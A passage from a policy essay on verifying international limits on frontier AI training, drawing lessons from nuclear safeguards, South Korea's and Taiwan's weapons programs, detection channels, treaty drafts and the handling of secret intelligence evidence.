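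Treaty inspectors also rely on spies. Baker (2023), who later led the six-layer survey, explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the IAEA depends on voluntary tips from national intelligence services and its own limited information to find secret sites. The agency's older safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. After Iraq nearly developed a bomb despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the system. Baker counts no known major failure of the strongest version, which includes the Additional Protocol. That is a good record, but it covers few known attempts and would leave out any failure that nobody discovered.

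### Plutonium, chips and copies

According to Baker, getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, and both materials are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive. A government that wanted plutonium in 1975 also needed a reprocessing plant, which few companies could sell. The United States could therefore set back South Korea's whole program by blocking one purchase.

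AI chips are also hard to make, but they have many more uses. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, compare them with the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use. An inspector who finds sarin has found a violation, but one who finds a cluster of chips has to judge whether the developers are using it to make something dangerous, such as a cyberweapon, or something harmless, such as a medical model.

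The difference is larger because AI models can be copied. Each additional bomb takes several more kilograms of plutonium, so a country that gives up its reprocessing plant also gives up the ability to make more bombs. A developer has to train a model only once, and closing the data center does not affect existing copies.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's answers, goes further because it can reproduce many of the stronger model's abilities without its weights. Suppose a laboratory takes a published model with 32 billion parameters and trains it five times over on 1,000 answers of 10,000 word fragments each, or 5 × 10^7 fragments in all. By the rule of thumb used in the South Korean example, this takes about

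6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^7) ≈ 10^19 operations.

A single H100 at half speed would finish this job in under three hours. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid more than 10^23 operations of further training on existing models, and this job would use one ten-thousandth of that limit.

Distillation works best for skills the stronger model already has, so it should help an ally catch up with the frontier more than pass it. If the stronger model runs on an American company's computers, the company may notice the large number of questions and cut off the account. If the model's weights are public, the laboratory can run it on its own machines, and no outsider has a record of the questions.

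Better algorithms reduce the need for chips too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. They consider clusters of 100,000 chips easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. At the estimated rate, work that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 1,000 after

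log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

An agreement that relied on finding large data centers would therefore have to lower its size threshold regularly or accept that more dangerous models could be trained in data centers below it. A plutonium rule does not need this adjustment because the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from year to year.

### Large training runs and small research projects

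Small research projects are much harder to detect than large training runs. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice large efforts, but concede a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on a different approach to AI without being noticed.

Such a project can still matter a great deal. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, reduced the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about seven. That one idea equaled roughly two years of normal progress, and another like it may come with little warning.

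South Korea's unreported experiments were similar in size to a small AI project, with about 14 scientists working on the laser enrichment. Missing them for years did little harm because reaching a bomb would have required industrial equipment. A useful algorithm doesn't have to be produced in quantity, so its inventors can send it to a team with a large cluster the same day. Missing a small project could therefore do more harm in AI than it did in the nuclear cases. Washington might get another chance to notice if someone used the idea in a large training run, unless the idea had made large runs unnecessary. This comparison is an inference from the two technologies.

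### Fifteen months at the pace of AI

American intelligence learned of the French negotiations in the fall of 1974, and Seoul canceled the plant about 15 months later, at the end of January 1976. *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon, 2008) also dates the end of the plan to early 1976, based on declassified South Korean documents, although Project 890 continued until that December.

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Over 15 months, that gives

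15 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 4.2 doublings,

or tasks about 18 times as long. Public models could already handle tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, their successors 15 months later would handle tasks of nearly 490 hours, about three months of full-time work.

The growth rate is more certain than the starting point. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but one plausible kind of error could change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The measure also covers mostly software tasks, so an 18-fold increase does not make a model 18 times as dangerous.

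Washington could take 15 months to deal with South Korea's nuclear weapons program because the program was slow. In January 1975, American intelligence thought Seoul might need ten years to build a weapon. Two months earlier, Kissinger's staff had written a report on South Korea that, according to Burr, was meant as a model for warning him of problems six to nine months before they became pressing. In AI, about two doublings now occur in that time.

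Most of the delay came from deciding what to do. Roughly a year passed between the report to Kissinger and his approval of the tougher threat, and Seoul gave in within two months of that approval. If Washington and an ally agreed in advance on a rule and the penalties for breaking it, they could save much of that time. Suppliers can also act faster than Kissinger did. Microsoft cut off Unit 8200 in 50 days, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models took effect almost at once.

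But the forbidden training run in the South Korean AI example took only 13 days. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), a system that detects such a run only after developers have trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning." Daley calls for checks during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in steps. An insider like Chang, who met his case officer every few months, would be too slow. A cloud operator could be fast enough if the ally used one and it reported large jobs when they began.

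### Channels that fail together

Suppose Washington has three ways to detect a forbidden training run in an allied country. An American chip seller has a 50% chance of noticing it, an American cloud operator has a 40% chance, and an American company whose hosted model helps to write the project's code has a 30% chance. These numbers are invented. If the three channels are independent, the chance that at least one of them detects the run is

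1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.79, or 79%.

All three depend on the ally using American suppliers. A government that bought its chips elsewhere, ran them itself and used an open model would escape all three, and the chance of detection would fall from 79% to zero. If half of all forbidden programs were run this way, Washington would detect about 40% of the total, and most of the programs it missed would be those that governments had tried hardest to hide.

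Adding a source inside the laboratory with a 20% chance of reporting the run raises the total chance of detection only slightly, to 83%, if the program uses American suppliers. If the program avoids them, the chance rises from zero to 20%. A weak source that does not depend on American suppliers can therefore be more useful than another strong one that does.

South Korea's French plant also did not depend on American supply, but a French diplomat confirmed the deal. If an ally turned to China for chips, its supplier would be much less likely to tell the United States.

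Baker and colleagues intend their six layers of verification to be largely independent for a similar reason. They also point out that hiding from one method can expose a program to another. For example, a government could put a data center underwater to avoid satellites, but it might have to hire one of the few companies that have built underwater data centers, whose employees could reveal the project.

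### What treaty proposals add

Satellites and spies cannot reliably show what a country's computers are calculating. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University's Martin School, therefore use them mainly to check that a state's declarations are complete. For the calculations themselves, they propose a procedure that needs the state's cooperation:

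1. The state's data center produces a short string of characters, called a cryptographic commitment, for the code and data in each job. The string does not reveal the contents, but it would no longer match if the state later changed them.
2. The state sends the encrypted code and data to a neutral data center that both sides have built and guard together.
3. Computers there check that the material matches the commitments and run tests to see whether the job followed the rules.
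4. The other side receives only the results.

The commitments could come from security features already in some leading chips, or from new equipment in the network connecting them. Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot verify rules on data center computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. They reach this conclusion despite assuming that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. The timetable depends on governments wanting the system enough to pay for it and let inspectors in.

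The technical layers in Baker and colleagues have similar aims. Security features inside chips could log what the chips do and might eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but an inspector may not trust the company that made them. Network taps would intercept data passing between chips. Sensors would measure power use, and a separate, trusted cluster would rerun parts of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Engineers could add some of these devices to existing data centers, but precise checks might require one for every chip, and Nvidia shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Devices outside the chips would work best where a small amount of undeclared computing is tolerable. As algorithms improve, that amount could become enough to train a dangerous model.

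The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would create a legal right to information that American officials would otherwise have to request as a favor or obtain by threats. Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100s, and would then have to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. If the treaty's Executive Council approved an inspection of a suspicious site, the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. A refusal would also carry more weight than it does between allies today because, as Baker and colleagues note, a treaty can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

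Yet the draft relies heavily on state intelligence. It calls the parties' own information gathering a "key source" and has the United States and China each run an independent verification effort that builds on its intelligence agencies. The treaty's technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned. Spies would help find undeclared sites, which inspectors would then visit to determine what was happening there. Even this very ambitious treaty would therefore keep part of the alliance model and add the access that model lacks.

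Past agreements also suggest who would do the inspecting. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. In multilateral treaties, inspectors from an institution carried out inspections in 47.4% of cases, about ten times the bilateral rate. Dozens of governments would struggle to coordinate inspections of one another, and findings from a neutral body are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. These figures show what governments chose, not necessarily what worked best, but they suggest that American inspectors could be normal in an agreement between Washington and Seoul alone and a less natural choice for a rule covering many allies and China. The Taiwan case differed even from most bilateral treaties,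 because Taiwan had no right to inspect American reactors.

Treaties can also fail before anyone inspects anything. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Daley expects a similar argument over AI to escalate, because a government that fears spying will limit what inspectors can see. The remaining uncertainty will lead its rival to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Washington avoided this argument in Taiwan by setting the terms itself.

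Governments may not have to begin with a complete verification system. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. Nonproliferation inspections, for instance, covered research reactors before they covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. Verification of AI programs could start similarly, with an arrangement between the United States and a few allies, though Baker does not discuss alliances.

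### Whether China could believe Washington

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to limit frontier training, and Beijing suspects a secret training run in Japan. Washington replies that its sources have found nothing. Beijing cannot question those sources, and it knows the United States may benefit from a more capable Japan. Beijing was also slow to trust Washington on the subject of Taiwan's nuclear program.

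Beijing would not have to depend on Washington's word, because China has its own satellites and spies and a strong reason to look for violations by American allies. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to check each other, since each would want to catch the other cheating. Washington could also give Beijing some of its evidence, as it eventually did over Taiwan.

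This reply works fairly well for a data center with 100,000 chips, which China could find without help, but poorly for a small research team or for one illegal run among many legal ones. In those cases China would need access to the site or reliable records of what the chips had done, and the alliance model provides neither.

A treaty would not automatically solve the problem either. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that governments have historically not called for formal challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspected violator. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require every member of the Executive Council to consent to an inspection, and the council would begin with only the United States and China. The United States could therefore block an inspection in Japan, and China could block one in a country close to it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual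 computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

### A monitor with its own AI companies

The United States kept a large nuclear arsenal while it told Taiwan to stop working on plutonium, so there is precedent for a monitor that possesses what it forbids to others. In AI, the United States also has companies that compete with the ones it would monitor. Daley notes that monitoring a training cluster could reveal how quickly a country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and how a laboratory organizes its most valuable work. An ally might worry that American developers could get this knowledge, and might also suspect that Washington had set a limit to protect those developers' lead.

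Even if Washington were completely fair, monitoring allies would not limit American laboratories, which build the most capable models. If the danger comes from the models themselves, a rule that applies only to allies covers only the less advanced ones.

Defenders of the alliance model could answer that Washington can check compliance without seeing trade secrets. This requires what Daley calls "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system should separate the compliance finding from all other information and let the inspected side verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The neutral data center that Harack and colleagues propose would apply the same principle. Washington could also accept equivalent checks in the United States. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors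 did the same at a plant in Utah.

Daley considers such filtering unproven against a hostile state. Allies might need less protection, since they already share many secrets. But he expects a country with a lasting lead in AI to have little reason to accept monitoring of its own work. If Washington did accept it, and let allies help control the equipment, the arrangement would be a form of treaty verification rather than a substitute for it.

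### Evidence that has to stay secret

An accusation based on an insider's report is hard to prove without exposing the insider, as Washington found with Chang. If Washington accused an ally of training a forbidden model and refused to show its evidence, the ally could deny the charge, and other governments would have to choose whom to believe.

One solution is to show the evidence to a few people whom both sides trust. Daley proposes such a panel to test how well monitoring methods work. The panel would keep the methods secret but publish its conclusions and how certain it was of them. A similar panel could examine evidence against an ally.

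Something close to this has already happened inside an AI company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal information about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Anthropic could remove anything confidential from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But METR had the right to tell readers when material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

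Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, and METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have some reason to trust METR because it is independent of Anthropic. A US intelligence agency is not independent of the US government, so a panel that judged American claims about an ally would need members from other countries, and the US government would have to show them secret intelligence.

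A more practical solution, seen in the nuclear cases, is to use secret evidence to find out where to look and then base the accusation on evidence that anyone can examine. The IAEA does this when it follows up an intelligence tip with its own inspection. Ingersoll's argument about how much plutonium the French plant could make also did not reveal a source. For an AI program, an insider's report could tell Washington which data center to examine, and chip counts, power records and operator logs could support the accusation. Most of those records would be inside the ally's data center, so Washington would still need the ally's permission to collect them or an agreement requiring the ally to admit inspectors.
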